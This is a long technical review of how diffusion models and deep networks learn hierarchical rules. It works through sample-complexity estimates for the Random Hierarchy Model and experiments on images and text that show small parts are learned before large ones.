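These results don't show whether training finds the right weights. Mei's bound on the number of samples applies to the network with the lowest training loss among all networks of a given size, and his analysis "does not consider optimization". Reaching the lowest possible loss would mean memorising the training samples, but the bound requires more samples than the network has weights, so the network has no room to store them all. Networks used in practice are often much larger, and gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that may not lead to the best solution.

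Cagnetta and colleagues showed that a network can fail to learn a solution it is able to represent, using the simpler task of identifying the root of a string. They changed the rules so that, at every level, every string of s symbols occurred equally often under every root. The tree was the same, and their convolutional networks were still deep enough to match it, but they did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all the valid strings.

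The smallest case of this modified grammar shows why. It has two symbols per level, and the root depends on whether the number of 1s in the string is odd or even. The rule is easy to apply once known, but it is hard to learn by gradient descent. All the tokens except one together give no information about the root, so a partial solution is no better than none and training gets no signal to improve it. In the ordinary RHM, random rules make some strings more common under one root than another, and training can start by learning these small differences.

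How a network trains also matters. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep networks in the lazy regime, where a network does not develop new internal features, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the length of the string, even though the networks matched the tree. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that, for ordinary RHM data, training can teach the layers of a deep convolutional network usable substitutes for the rules, one level after another, from strings labelled with their roots.

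### How real data differ from the RHM

In the RHM, tokens 1 and 2 always belong together, and so do tokens 3 and 4, so there is no need to work out which tokens form a unit, a task linguists call *parsing*. In real text, phrases vary in length ("she" and "the woman on the train" can fill the same place in a sentence), and in a photograph a face can begin at any pixel. Images may not form trees, since objects overlap and hide one another. Sclocchi and colleagues mention earlier work that described images by their detail at different scales and positions and found a graph that was not a tree, though they suggest that the choice of hidden variables could explain this.

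The RHM is also unambiguous. Every valid pair of tokens has only one possible parent, whereas many English words and phrases have several. In "the complex houses married soldiers", a reader is likely to take "the complex houses" as a noun phrase and then has to reread the sentence, because "complex" is the noun and "houses" is the verb.

With equal rule probabilities, no valid string is rarer than any other, as *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* points out. In real data, a few words and objects are very common and most are rare. An RHM experiment can therefore test whether a model generates valid combinations, but not whether it handles rare ones as well as common ones. The mathematics extends easily to unequal probabilities, because belief propagation only has to multiply each term by the probability of its rule. Cagnetta and colleagues expected unequal probabilities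 to produce several characteristic training-set sizes instead of one.

Context dependence is harder to add. A context-free grammar can make verbs agree with their subjects by having separate symbols for singular and plural phrases. But the objects in an image have to match in lighting direction, camera angle, season and artistic style. The grammar could enforce this only by having a separate version of each symbol for every combination of these. The vocabulary would be far too large, and the advantage of having few rules would disappear.

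Because of these differences, success on the RHM could depend on simplifying properties that real data lack. The most worrying is the fixed tree, which gives every unit the same boundaries in every sample.

### A version with varying trees

*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets the tree's shape vary, which introduces ambiguity. In its version of the RHM, each hidden symbol has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three. A grammar with L levels generates strings of between 2^L and 3^L tokens, and the number of possible tree shapes grows exponentially with string length.

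They give the example "efdef", from a grammar with two levels. This five-token string can split into "ef" and "def" or into "efd" and "ef". Both splits are valid under the rules they drew and lead to different roots. No two hidden symbols produce the same pair or triple, but strings can still be ambiguous because a valid pair can also be part of a valid triple.

When the boundaries are unknown, the *inside algorithm* replaces the upward pass. For every stretch of tokens and every hidden symbol, it computes the probability that the symbol would generate that stretch, starting with short stretches and combining them into longer ones. Many symbols that could have generated a stretch did not. If the rules use only a small fraction of the possible pairs and triples, most of these false candidates fit into no complete tree, and the root can be identified. If the fraction is large, even the ideal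 algorithm often can't tell which root generated the string.

Parley and colleagues then asked how a learner could discover the rules from strings labelled with their roots. Their algorithm measures how strongly each pair of adjacent tokens correlates with the root. Pairs whose tokens share a parent have strong correlations, and two pairs with the same pattern of correlations have the same parent symbol. To find valid triples, the algorithm first subtracts the correlations due to the pairs inside them. It then replaces the pairs and triples with candidate parents and repeats the process one level up. Parley and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the rules when the correlations are exact and the vocabulary is very large.

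With real samples, the correlations have to stand out from random fluctuations. This requires a number of training strings of order

(2/p₂²)^(L−1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1)

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol becomes a pair. Suppose pairs and triples are equally likely, so that p₂ = 1/2. Each additional level then makes a typical string 2.5 times as long and multiplies the number of samples by 8m₂. This is polynomial growth in the length of the string. With three levels and 16 symbols per level, and ignoring an unknown constant, the formula gives about 16,000 strings if the rules use a sixteenth of all pairs and triples, and about a million if they use a quarter.

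Parley and colleagues tested the conjecture that neural networks need the same number of training samples, using convolutional networks and transformers. When they divided the size of each training set by the number predicted for its grammar, the learning curves for different vocabulary sizes overlapped. For the convolutional networks, this held for sparse and moderately dense rules. With the most ambiguous grammars, the networks' error levelled off at the lowest value that any method could reach. The constant factor multiplying the prediction depended on the architecture. With three levels, a network designed around pairs and triples needed far fewer samples than a transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network fell in between.

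So deep networks can handle unknown boundaries and ambiguous strings without exponentially many samples. But the networks in these experiments only had to name the root, and every training string was labeled with the correct answer. A diffusion model has to produce the whole string and usually learns from data without labels for the hidden symbols, so it would have to find the boundaries from correlations among the tokens. Parley and colleagues expect something similar to work for predicting the next token, but they leave this to future research and do not study generation. Their grammars are also context-free, and their trees have the same depth everywhere, which excludes rules such as "if S1, then S2" that put one sentence inside another.

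## How many samples the composition rules take to learn

The strings used to train a diffusion model on a grammar don't include the hidden symbols, but the model can still infer them because synonyms, the different strings that one hidden symbol can produce, occur in the same contexts. The choice of synonym doesn't affect the rest of the tree, so the surrounding tokens follow the same statistics whichever one is chosen.

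The small grammar from the previous section, with hidden symbols P, Q and R, shows this. Suppose someone who doesn't know the rules collects many of its strings and counts how often each token comes third, separately for each possible first pair. With enough strings, the frequencies are:

| First pair | Third token is a | Third token is b | Third token is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
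| c a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a c | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| b c | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c c | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The six pairs form three groups, with identical rows within each group, and these groups are exactly the strings of P, Q and R. "a b" and "c a" have no token in common in the same position, but their contexts show that they belong to the same group.

After naming the groups, the observer can rewrite every four-token string as a pair of group names and look for regularities. Only six of the nine possible pairs occur. In a deeper grammar, the observer would then group these pairs by comparing their contexts, and continue up the tree. The procedure stops just below the root. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, note that the observer can't tell from unlabelled strings which of the top pairs belong to the same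 root, because nothing lies outside the root to serve as context. A model that only has to generate valid strings doesn't need this information.

Favero and colleagues compare the procedure to word2vec, a method from 2013 in which a shallow neural network learns a representation of each word by predicting the words near it. Words with similar neighbours, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", end up with similar representations. The researchers propose that a diffusion model does the same with strings of symbols, one level at a time.

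Treating "a b" and "c a" alike helps a network denoise. If the third token is missing and the first pair is "a b", the best prediction is the first row of the table. Treating the two pairs alike lets the network estimate that row from examples of both.

### When a correlation becomes detectable

If the exact frequencies were known, grouping synonyms would be trivial. But a finite training set gives only estimates, so two synonyms will have slightly different counts by chance. Learning the groups therefore takes enough samples for the real differences between groups to exceed these chance differences.

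Favero and colleagues measure the relation between a token and a group of s neighbouring symbols, called a tuple, by their correlation:

C = Prob(token and tuple together) − Prob(token) × Prob(tuple)

C is zero if the two are independent. In the small grammar, the pair "a b" starts a sixth of all strings, and the third token is "a" in half of those and in a third of all strings. Their correlation is therefore 1/6 × 1/2 − 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/36.

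The chance error in C is the easier quantity to estimate. A given token has a probability of about 1/v, where v is the number of symbols in each vocabulary. There are vm valid tuples, where m is the number of synonyms per hidden symbol, so a given tuple has a probability of about 1/(vm). A particular token and tuple should then occur together about P/(v²m) times in P training strings. A count of this kind typically varies by its own square root, and dividing by P to get a frequency gives

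noise ≈ (v²mP)^(−1/2)

The size of C itself depends on which rules the grammar happens to have, so Favero and colleagues average C² over all the grammars that the random draw could produce. Consider token 1 and the pair formed by tokens 3 and 4, with s = 2 and large v and m. The average has three ingredients:

- *The two parents.* The rules allow a fraction f = m/v of all pairs of parent symbols. Each allowed pair has probability 1/(vm) and the others have probability zero. The average squared deviation from independence is therefore (1 − f)/(v³m).
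- *The rule that produces tokens 3 and 4.* Their parent becomes this particular pair with probability 1/m, which divides the squared correlation by m².
- *The rule that produces token 1.* Different parents can produce the same first token, and each parent has m rules with various first tokens. Averaging over these possibilities blurs the connection and divides the squared correlation by another factor of m.

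The result is C² ≈ (1 − f)/(v³m⁴). For a tuple further away, the path from token 1 up to the common ancestor passes through more rules, and each of them blurs the connection by another factor of m. Number the levels from the bottom, so that level-1 rules produce the visible tokens, and let ℓ be the level of the rule at which the two branches meet. Leaving out the factor 1 − f, the typical correlation is

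signal ≈ (v³m^(ℓ+2))^(−1/2)

At higher levels, the tuple consists of hidden symbols that the learner has already identified. There are still vm valid tuples, so the noise stays the same while the signal shrinks. The correlation becomes detectable when the two are equal:

1/(v³m^(ℓ+2)) = 1/(v²mP), and therefore P ≈ v · m^(ℓ+1)

The bottom level is an exception because visible tuples have no internal structure to exploit. The model has to be trained on each of the vm valid tuples, which takes on the order of vm samples.

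For the running example, with v = 6, m = 4 and strings of 16 tokens, the formula gives:

| Level of the rules | Tokens that one rule spans | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | vm = 24 |
| 2 | 4 | vm³ = 384 |
| 3 | 8 | vm⁴ = 1,536 |
| 4 | 16 | vm⁵ = 6,144 |

So about 6,000 strings, roughly one in a million of the grammar's 6.44 billion valid strings, should be enough to learn all its rules. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the argument leaves the constant in front of the formula unknown. Restoring the factor 1 − f, which is 1/3 here, triples the estimate to about 18,000. The models in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* needed no more than 20,000 strings, which is compatible with the estimate, but a single training-set size can't confirm a scaling law. The derivation also assumes that v and m are large, while here they are only 6 and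 4.

Doubling the depth to L = 8 shows how the requirement grows. The strings now have 256 tokens, and there are about 10^154 valid ones. The formula gives v · m⁹, or about 1.6 million samples. The strings are 16 times as long and the number of samples is 256 times as large, so the requirement grows as the square of the length. For the whole tree, with strings of length d = s^L, Favero and colleagues write it as

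v · m^(L+1) = v · m · d^(log m / log s)

This is polynomial in d, as the third premise of the compositional explanation requires, but the exponent depends on m and s. It is 2 when m = 4 and s = 2. With sixteen synonyms per symbol and the same s, it would be 4, so doubling the length would multiply the number of samples by 16.

Replacing tuples with hidden symbols greatly reduces the number of samples needed at higher levels. Korchinski and colleagues explain that each rule the learner hasn't yet worked out on the path between the token and the tuple multiplies that number by m. In the running example, the path from token 1 to a pair of visible tokens in the other half of the string passes through seven rules, so detecting their correlation would take about v · m⁷ ≈ 98,000 samples. Once the learner has identified the hidden symbols in the other half, only five rules remain, and the number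 drops to the 6,144 in the table. With eight levels, it drops from 6.4 billion to 1.6 million.

### What trained networks do

To test the prediction, Favero and colleagues trained convolutional U-Nets on RHM strings corrupted by randomly replacing tokens. Each network had one resolution step for every level of the grammar and 8,192 channels per layer, which gave it more than enough capacity to memorise its training set. They generated 1,024 strings from each trained network and measured the fraction that obeyed the rules at each level. For example, the invalid string "c a b c" from the small grammar would pass at level 1 and fail at level 2.

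The networks learned the rules in order, from the lowest level up. Networks trained on medium-sized sets produced strings whose short stretches were valid but did not fit together. The training-set size at which each level improved agreed well with m^(ℓ+1). The order was the same when every training step used fresh strings, so it does not depend on repeating a limited dataset.

Favero and colleagues found the same pattern without using the rules, by measuring how strongly pairs of tokens depended on each other in a million generated strings. Models trained on small sets produced strings in which only nearby tokens were correlated. With larger training sets, the correlations extended further, and at about 100,000 training strings they fell off with distance as the grammar predicts.

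They then varied the number of synonyms, m, in two-level grammars and measured the training-set size at which half the generated strings obeyed the top-level rules. This size grew roughly as m³, the predicted m^(L+1) for L = 2. A different threshold gave the same scaling.

If networks learn by grouping synonyms, an algorithm that does only that should need a similar number of samples. Favero and colleagues wrote one that measures the correlations between tuples and a single visible token, then groups the tuples with k-means, a standard clustering method. A second version uses correlations with a whole tuple of visible tokens instead. Both versions needed a number of samples proportional to m³, and the U-Net needed a number closer to the second version's. This is stronger evidence for synonym grouping than the exponent alone, although two methods can need similar amounts of data without working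 in the same way.

For three-level grammars, Favero and colleagues report the scaling with m only for the clustering algorithm, which followed the predicted m⁴. Korchinski and colleagues trained transformers on four-level grammars to fill in masked tokens, the task on which masked diffusion models also train, and found that the number of samples needed followed the predicted v · m⁵. This is only partial evidence about how diffusion models learn deeper grammars, because these transformers were not diffusion models and their training did not cover the full range of noise levels that generation requires.

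Favero and colleagues also looked inside the U-Nets. They replaced tuples in an input string with synonyms and measured how much the activity of each layer changed:

sensitivity = (average squared change after swapping synonyms) / (average squared difference between unrelated strings)

Sensitivity is near 0 when a layer represents synonyms in the same way, and 1 when swapping synonyms changes the layer's activity as much as switching to an unrelated string. As the training set grew, the deeper layers on the descending side of the U-Net became insensitive first to synonyms at the lowest level and then to those at higher levels. On the ascending side, the layers gradually became sensitive again, as they must to produce specific output tokens. A network began to follow the rules at a given level at about the training-set size where it became insensitive to synonyms one level below.

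This is what we would expect to see inside a network that computes the hidden symbols. But the experiment changed the inputs, not the network's internal representations, so it does not prove that the network uses those representations to generate valid strings.

The bottom-up order depends on the task as well as the grammar. When Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to identify the root of a string, the networks became insensitive to synonyms at all levels at the same training-set size. In that task, the visible tuples are furthest from what the network has to predict, so the first step is the hardest, and a training set large enough for that step is large enough for the others. In denoising, the network predicts a visible token, so the first step is the easiest.

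### From a detectable correlation to a learned rule

The derivation of v · m^(ℓ+1) shows when the training data contain enough information to separate the synonyms by counting. To turn this into a prediction about neural networks, Favero and colleagues have to assume that a U-Net learns the rules at a given level as soon as the corresponding correlations are detectable. Their experiments support this assumption, but it has not been proved.

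They do prove a small part of it. Consider a linear model that predicts the token following a tuple and has a separate weight for every combination of tuple and token. Its weights start at the logarithm of each token's overall frequency. After one step of gradient descent with step size η, they become

weight(token, tuple) = log frequency(token) + η · Ĉ(token, tuple)

where Ĉ is the correlation measured in the training set. Applied to the small grammar, one step raises the weight of a after "a b" by about η/36 and lowers the weights of b and c by η/72 each. The weights for the synonym "c a" change by the same amounts, apart from sampling noise. If the training set is much larger than vm³/(1 − f), the noise is small and the model has in effect grouped the synonyms.

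The model in this proof is much simpler than a U-Net. It receives each tuple as a single symbol, so it doesn't need to learn which tokens to combine. It has one layer, takes one step, and learns only the first set of hidden symbols. The argument for the higher levels also concerns low noise, where a single token is wrong and the rest of the string is intact, whereas a sampler starts from pure noise. Parley and colleagues consider a full mathematical description of gradient descent in deep networks to be currently far out of reach.

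More basically, the correlations have to exist. In the modified grammars that the deep networks of Cagnetta and colleagues failed to learn, each tuple is equally common under every root, so counting cannot separate the synonyms, however many samples there are. Parley and colleagues conclude that typical grammars and worst-case grammars differ in whether networks can learn them. They also cite a 2012 proof that fitting a probabilistic grammar to data is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

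The polynomial formula applies to grammars with randomly drawn rules, which nearly always leave some correlations. It is relevant to English or photographs only if their rules also leave correlations. The success of word2vec is good evidence that the rules for words do, since the method would fail if context carried no information about which words are interchangeable.

### What has been proved for deep networks

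The proof in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* removes the need for an assumption about training when the task is to identify the root. The convolutional network has one layer per level of the grammar, and training starts with the layer that reads the tokens.

That layer learns to predict the root from the first tuple alone. A single tuple rarely determines the root, so the layer's best prediction is the probability of each root given the tuple. In the small grammar, if the first pair is "a b" or "c a", the root is equally likely to be X or Z. The root must be X or Y after "b b" or "a c", and Y or Z after "b c" or "c c". Two tuples get the same output exactly when they are synonyms, so the outputs can represent the hidden symbols P, Q and R. The next layer takes these outputs as its input and does the same one level up.

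The proof shows that small errors don't build up from layer to layer, because making a higher layer much more accurate requires only slightly more accuracy from the layer below. The total number of samples needed is close to m^L, multiplied by factors that matter much less for long strings. This agrees with the n_c · m^L that Cagnetta and colleagues had found in experiments with n_c possible roots. For the running example, n_c · m^L is 1,536. In their experiments, networks with only two layers needed far more samples, a number proportional to the total number of valid strings.

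The proof requires that every valid tuple occurs reasonably often and that tuples with different parents give sufficiently different probabilities for the root. Random rules provably satisfy these conditions when v, m and s all grow slowly with the length of the string. The network's designer must also know s in advance, so that the filters line up with the tuples. Practitioners normally train all the layers of a network together, and a diffusion model has no labels for the roots. The proof therefore makes it more plausible that gradient descent can discover a hierarchy of rules, but doesn't establish this for diffusion.

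In *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, Wu and Cai (2026) study diffusion directly but do not analyze gradient descent. They assume that the data come from, or are close to, a mixture of R *hidden Markov trees*. In each tree, every position in the text has a hidden state with J possible values. The states depend on one another along the branches, and each token depends only on the state at its own position. The R trees can have different shapes, and the transformer receives no information about them.

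For texts of d tokens from a vocabulary of K, when J is not too large, Wu and Cai prove that a number of training texts of order

d² · R · J · K / ε

is enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's. The sampler also has to take enough steps, so that it doesn't fill in too many related tokens independently. Earlier bounds for masked diffusion could grow with the number of possible texts, K^d, even when the data had a simple hidden structure.

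For texts of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, ten trees, 100 hidden states and ε = 1, the formula gives 5 × 10¹³ texts. This is an upper limit, and real networks may need far fewer.

Like Mei's bound for U-Nets, the result applies to the network with the lowest training loss and avoids memorisation by limiting the network's size, whereas Favero and colleagues used large U-Nets and stopped training early. Neither this proof nor the one for layer-by-layer training describes how ordinary diffusion training proceeds.

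### The same rules from fewer samples

Learning a grammar by predicting tokens takes v · m^(L+1) samples, but Korchinski and colleagues showed that a learner that predicts its own hidden symbols needs only about v · m³, however deep the tree is.

Changing what the learner predicts reduces the number of samples it needs. A model that denoises tokens always relates what it has found to visible tokens, which are further from the hidden symbols at each higher level. A learner that has identified the level-1 symbols can instead learn which of them occur near each other, without using the tokens. The nearest useful symbols are then always three rules apart, as they were at the bottom of the tree, so every level is as easy to learn as the first.

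For the running example, this reduces the number of samples needed from 6,144 to 384, with unknown constants in both cases. With eight levels, it falls from 1.6 million to the same 384. Korchinski and colleagues say the number of samples needed to predict tokens grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. This is equivalent to polynomial growth in the length of the string, because the length grows exponentially with depth.

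The proof applies to a clustering algorithm that works upwards level by level, and it assumes that the valid tuples are about equally common and that their contexts are distinct enough to separate. The algorithm recovers every set of hidden symbols except the root. In simulations with five levels, the number of samples it needed grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3. The exponent was about 2.9 for a neural network built as a stack of modules, each predicting the symbols produced by the one below. Changing the network's depth from three to seven levels did not change the number of samples it needed.

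The existing method data2vec behaved in the same way, although it wasn't designed as a hierarchy. In data2vec, one network receives a string with some tokens masked and is trained to predict the internal activity of a second network, a slowly updated copy of the first that receives the whole string. As the first network learns hidden symbols, they become part of the copy's activity, so the first network then has to predict them too. On four-level grammars, the exponent was about 2.8. The masked-token transformers described above had the same number of parameters and trained on the same kind of data, but needed v · m⁵ samples.

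When a U-Net diffusion model produces strings with valid parts and an invalid whole, the training set may already contain enough information to learn the remaining rules, which the model misses because token-level denoising extracts that information inefficiently. Data2vec learns representations and does not generate strings. Korchinski and colleagues suggest combining its training with token-level denoising, but they have not shown that this would give a generative model the same reduction in training samples.

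### Why there is no number for photographs or English

Cagnetta and colleagues put realistic values into the formula to estimate how many images a network needs to learn to classify CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, n_c · m^L gives about 1,000 to 30,000 images, which is comparable to what modern networks need.

The agreement means little, because the values of m and L are reasonable guesses, not measurements. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a tree with three levels must divide every part into about ten smaller ones. But the photographs don't determine which tree to use. A tree that divided each part into two would need ten levels, and the same range of m would then give an estimate of between 98 million and 6 trillion images.

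For a diffusion model, the estimate also depends on v, the number of different hidden symbols at each level. Nobody has measured v, m or L for photographs or for English. Measuring them would require deciding what counts as a part at each level and when two parts are interchangeable, which can depend on context. For example, "large" can replace "big" in many sentences but not in "big sister". Because the formula raises m to the power L + 1, a threefold error in m changes the estimate by a factor of 81 with three levels and by a factor of nearly 20,000 with eight.

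Even if these quantities were known, there might be no single number of samples, because the formula assumes that all the synonyms of a symbol are equally common. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* drops this assumption at one level of its grammar, where the k-th rule for each symbol has a probability proportional to 1/k^α. If one synonym is a hundred times rarer than another, it takes roughly a hundred times as many training strings to appear as often, so a model could learn the common rules long before the rare ones. If the shape of the tree varies, the formula of Parley and colleagues adds further unknowns.

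Predicting the order of learning doesn't require knowing any of these values. As long as symbols have more than one synonym, v · m^(ℓ+1) increases with ℓ, so a model trained on photographs or text should get small parts right before large ones.

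## Tests on real images and text: do small parts come before large ones?

Researchers can look for the effects of layered rules in photographs and text without knowing the rules themselves. A model should learn small parts before large ones. After training, if researchers add noise to a real sample and use the model to remove it, the large parts should all change at about the same noise level, while the small parts should change gradually as the noise increases.

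### Noising a photograph partway

The experiment starts from a real image instead of pure noise. The experimenter adds noise to the image for t of the forward process's T steps, then lets the model denoise it from there. The model returns almost the same image when t is small and an unrelated one when t equals T. Ho and colleagues tried this on photographs of faces in their 2020 DDPM paper and reported that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. Sclocchi and colleagues disagree with them about what survives heavy noise.

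The experiments used a diffusion model trained without labels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. At low noise, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. At higher noise, the leopard became another animal, but a wolf generated from it had similar eyes, nose and ears, and a butterfly had the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a car turned into a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights.

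To measure this on 10,000 images, they passed each original and its regenerated version through ConvNeXt, a network trained to classify photographs. Its early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and its last layers to whole objects. Similarity between the two images in the early layers fell gradually as t increased. In the final layer it stayed high, then dropped sharply near t = T/2, where the category changed. Beyond that point, similarity was higher in the early layers than in the final layer. Three versions of another classifier, ResNet, gave the same result.

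Belief propagation on the ten-level RHM produces the same crossing. Below the critical noise level, the root is more likely to be recovered than any single token. At that level, the probability of recovering the root drops sharply. Beyond it, the denoiser can still recover many tokens from their own noisy values, but they end up in a string with a different root.

Any data that fall into separate clusters will show a sudden change of category, not just data generated by a grammar. Sclocchi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions, with a small classifier trained to tell them apart. The class changed at about 0.6T, but all the classifier's layers changed with it and no curves crossed.

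The mixture's cluster centres are at (1, 1, …, 1) and (−1, −1, …, −1), and each coordinate varies around its centre with variance 1. At noise level σ = 10, the exact denoiser keeps only 1/(1 + σ²), or about 1%, of each coordinate's original deviation from the centre. It still returns the right class more than 99% of the time, because it can use all 1,024 coordinates together. As noise increases, the details in this mixture therefore disappear long before the class does, whereas in photographs some details outlast the class.

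This rules out a simple mixture, but the surviving features may not be parts in the grammatical sense. Early classifier layers respond to colour, and a large patch of colour survives heavy noise because the noise averages out over many pixels. This averaging could explain a butterfly with a leopard's colours. The wolf's ears are harder to explain this way, but they are only one example, and the similarity curves don't separate shapes from colours.

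### Pieces that change together

If a hidden symbol changes, everything below it in the tree may change too. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, therefore looked at which tokens change together. They noised and denoised the same sample many times and recorded whether each token i had changed. The covariance of the records for tokens i and j, averaged over samples, is C_ij, and from these they computed the *susceptibility*

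χ = (sum of C_ij over all pairs i, j) / (sum of C_ii over all i)

where the pairs in the upper sum include i = j. If every token changes independently, χ is 1. If the tokens change in independent blocks of five, χ is 5, so it measures the typical size of a block.

For the RHM, the theory predicts that blocks are largest at the noise level where the root is lost. Suppose the noise is slightly above or below this critical level. The difference grows by a constant factor from one level of the tree to the next, until the hidden symbols are either safely recovered or lost. The closer the noise is to critical, the more levels this takes, and each extra level multiplies the length of the affected stretch by s. The length of the blocks therefore follows a power law:

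length ∝ |ε − ε*|^(−ν)

where ε is the noise level and ε* its critical value. For the grammar in their simulations, with two children per symbol, ν is about 1.78, so halving the distance to the critical level makes the blocks about 3.4 times as long. Exact simulations with nine levels agreed with this. At still higher noise the blocks shrink again, because the whole string is new and each token matches the old one only by chance.

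For text, they used a masked diffusion model and passages of 128 tokens from WikiText2, a set of Wikipedia articles. One passage describes American soldiers under siege in the Korean War:

| Tokens masked | What the model returned |
|---|---|
| 30% | The same siege, with "food and supplies" changed to "food and fuel" |
| 50% | Still a North Korean attack, but in March instead of September, and with a secure border |
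| 70% | North Americans, farm crews and miners in revolt |
| 90% | The excavation of a burial site |

The test used 300 passages, with 50 repetitions at each masking level. As masking increased, the distance over which changes were correlated grew to 7 or 8 tokens, peaking when about 60% of the text was masked, and then declined. The susceptibility peaked at the same masking level.

Pixels are a poor unit for images, so the researchers divided each image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches, described each patch by its features in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and measured how much these features changed. On 344 ImageNet photographs, the susceptibility peaked at 0.6 to 0.7T, around the point where the category changed.

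These peaks are small for a transition. In text, they reach only seven or eight tokens, the length of a phrase or short clause, in passages of 128 tokens, and the researchers summed the correlations only up to a distance of ten tokens. They could add levels to the RHM and check that the transition sharpens, but this test is impossible with English. The image grid is only seven patches wide, which makes it hard to tell a power law from other kinds of decay.

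### Would other data show the same peak?

Photographs have strong correlations between distant pixels, and these alone might produce large blocks. To check, Sclocchi and colleagues analysed a *Gaussian random field*, a random image that has structure at every scale but no parts. It is built from independent waves of different frequencies. Their strengths are normally distributed, with a variance that falls with frequency k as k^(−a), much as it does in photographs.

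Noise of variance σ² hides every wave whose variance is below σ², so it hides all frequencies above k* = σ^(−2/a). The model redraws those waves and recovers the rest. With a = 1, doubling σ divides k* by four, so the changed regions become four times as wide. They keep growing until pure noise, where the whole image is new. In a random field, the size of the changed regions therefore has no peak at an intermediate noise level, unlike in text and photographs.

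A mixture with many classes can have a peak in susceptibility even though it has no length scale. Favero argues that Gaussian mixtures don't produce the peak either, because they have no spatial structure. But in a mixture with 100 tokens and 1,000 equally likely classes, suppose each token changes with probability 0.3 if the class stays the same and 0.9 if it changes, independently of the other tokens once the class's outcome is fixed. At low noise the class always stays the same, and χ is 1. When the class is as likely to change as to stay the same, χ is about 38, because a change of class alters most tokens at once. At full noise the class almost always changes, and χ falls back to 1.4.

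In this mixture, any two tokens are equally correlated, whether they are neighbours or 90 places apart, whereas in WikiText the correlations faded over several tokens. This decay with distance is therefore better evidence against a mixture than the peak is.

### Many small steps in a row

One round of noising and denoising shows what changes together, and repeating it with each output as the next input shows which features last. *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* analyses such chains in the RHM, starting with the smallest step, which masks one token and fills it in again. In the small grammar, this step can turn "c a b b" into "c c b b", which changes the root, but if the last token is masked, it can only be filled in with b again.

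Whether a long chain of these steps can reach most valid strings depends on the rule density f. If each accepted change makes more than one new change possible on average, the chain can reach most valid strings. Otherwise, it stays near its starting point. For very deep trees with two children per symbol, the boundary between these cases is at f ≈ 0.40, according to the paper's formula.

The product sf determines whether errors grow as they move up the tree, and it also predicts which levels change fastest. If sf is below 1, high levels change more slowly than low ones when few tokens are masked at a time. Masking more tokens at a time eventually reverses the order.

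The researchers tested this on 256 texts of 128 tokens with LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model. They compared each text with its original in the layers of Mistral 7B, a conventional language model. With small steps, deeper layers stayed similar to the original for longer than early layers did. With about 80% of tokens masked per step, the order reversed. A test on ImageNet, using ConvNeXt layers, gave a similar pattern, but it covered only 20 photographs, and at high noise the deep layers lost similarity only slightly faster than the early ones.

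The reversal is more informative than the slow change of deep features. In a Gaussian random field, a wave with variance λ keeps on average a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of its original value at each step, where σ is the noise level. With σ = 1, a coarse wave with λ = 100 keeps 99% and a fine wave with λ = 1 keeps 50%. With σ = 10, they keep 50% and 1%. Coarse structure lasts longer than fine structure at every noise level, so a random field also predicts slow change at large scales, but it never predicts a reversal.

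The paper classes natural language as a sparse grammar, where a chain that takes small steps stays trapped. The chains were too short to establish this, because a slow chain and a trapped one look alike over a short run. LLaDA's errors accumulated, and the text became nonsense after about 300 maskings in total, little more than two per token.

### What models learn first

The experiments described so far used fully trained models. To track the order of learning, Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The model was a transformer with about 165 million parameters, trained on about 10¹⁰ tokens in a single pass. They saved copies of it during training and generated about a million tokens with each.

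After 10⁸ training tokens, the output was a jumble ("typeted in diversity adventure allow price"). After 10⁹, the words formed phrases, but the sentences made little sense ("But this way you became organic"). After 10¹⁰, the model wrote long sentences with a consistent narrator, but the story drifted from a winter walk to a prison cell and a football match.

Correlations between tokens in the generated text showed the same progression. Until training reached about 7 × 10⁷ tokens, less than 1% of the total, the correlations were no larger than chance would produce in the half a million pairs the researchers measured. They then appeared between nearby tokens and gradually extended to more distant ones. A separate test of how well the models used contexts of different lengths gave a consistent result.

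The grammar predicts this order, but so does the much weaker assumption that correlations shrink with distance. Detecting a correlation of size C takes a number of samples proportional to 1/C². If correlations in English were inversely proportional to distance, a model would need a hundred times as much text to detect one at ten times the distance. Any learner limited by its data would therefore pick up short-range structure first, whether or not the text was generated from a tree. Favero and colleagues tested only the order on OpenWebText, whereas in the RHM they could also check how the amount of data needed grew from one level to the next.

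For images, the researchers trained a U-Net with about 120 million parameters on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The model first generated textures, then broader regions of colour and vague shapes. After 10,000 training steps, it generated object-like pieces that didn't fit together. By then it had trained on about a million images, each only once, so repetition of the training data played no part. Coherent scenes with recognisable objects came last.

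One test compared 10,000 generated images from each stage with real ones, using features from the layers of a ResNet-18 classifier. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of features, which is zero when their distributions match, levelled off for the early layers before the deeper ones.

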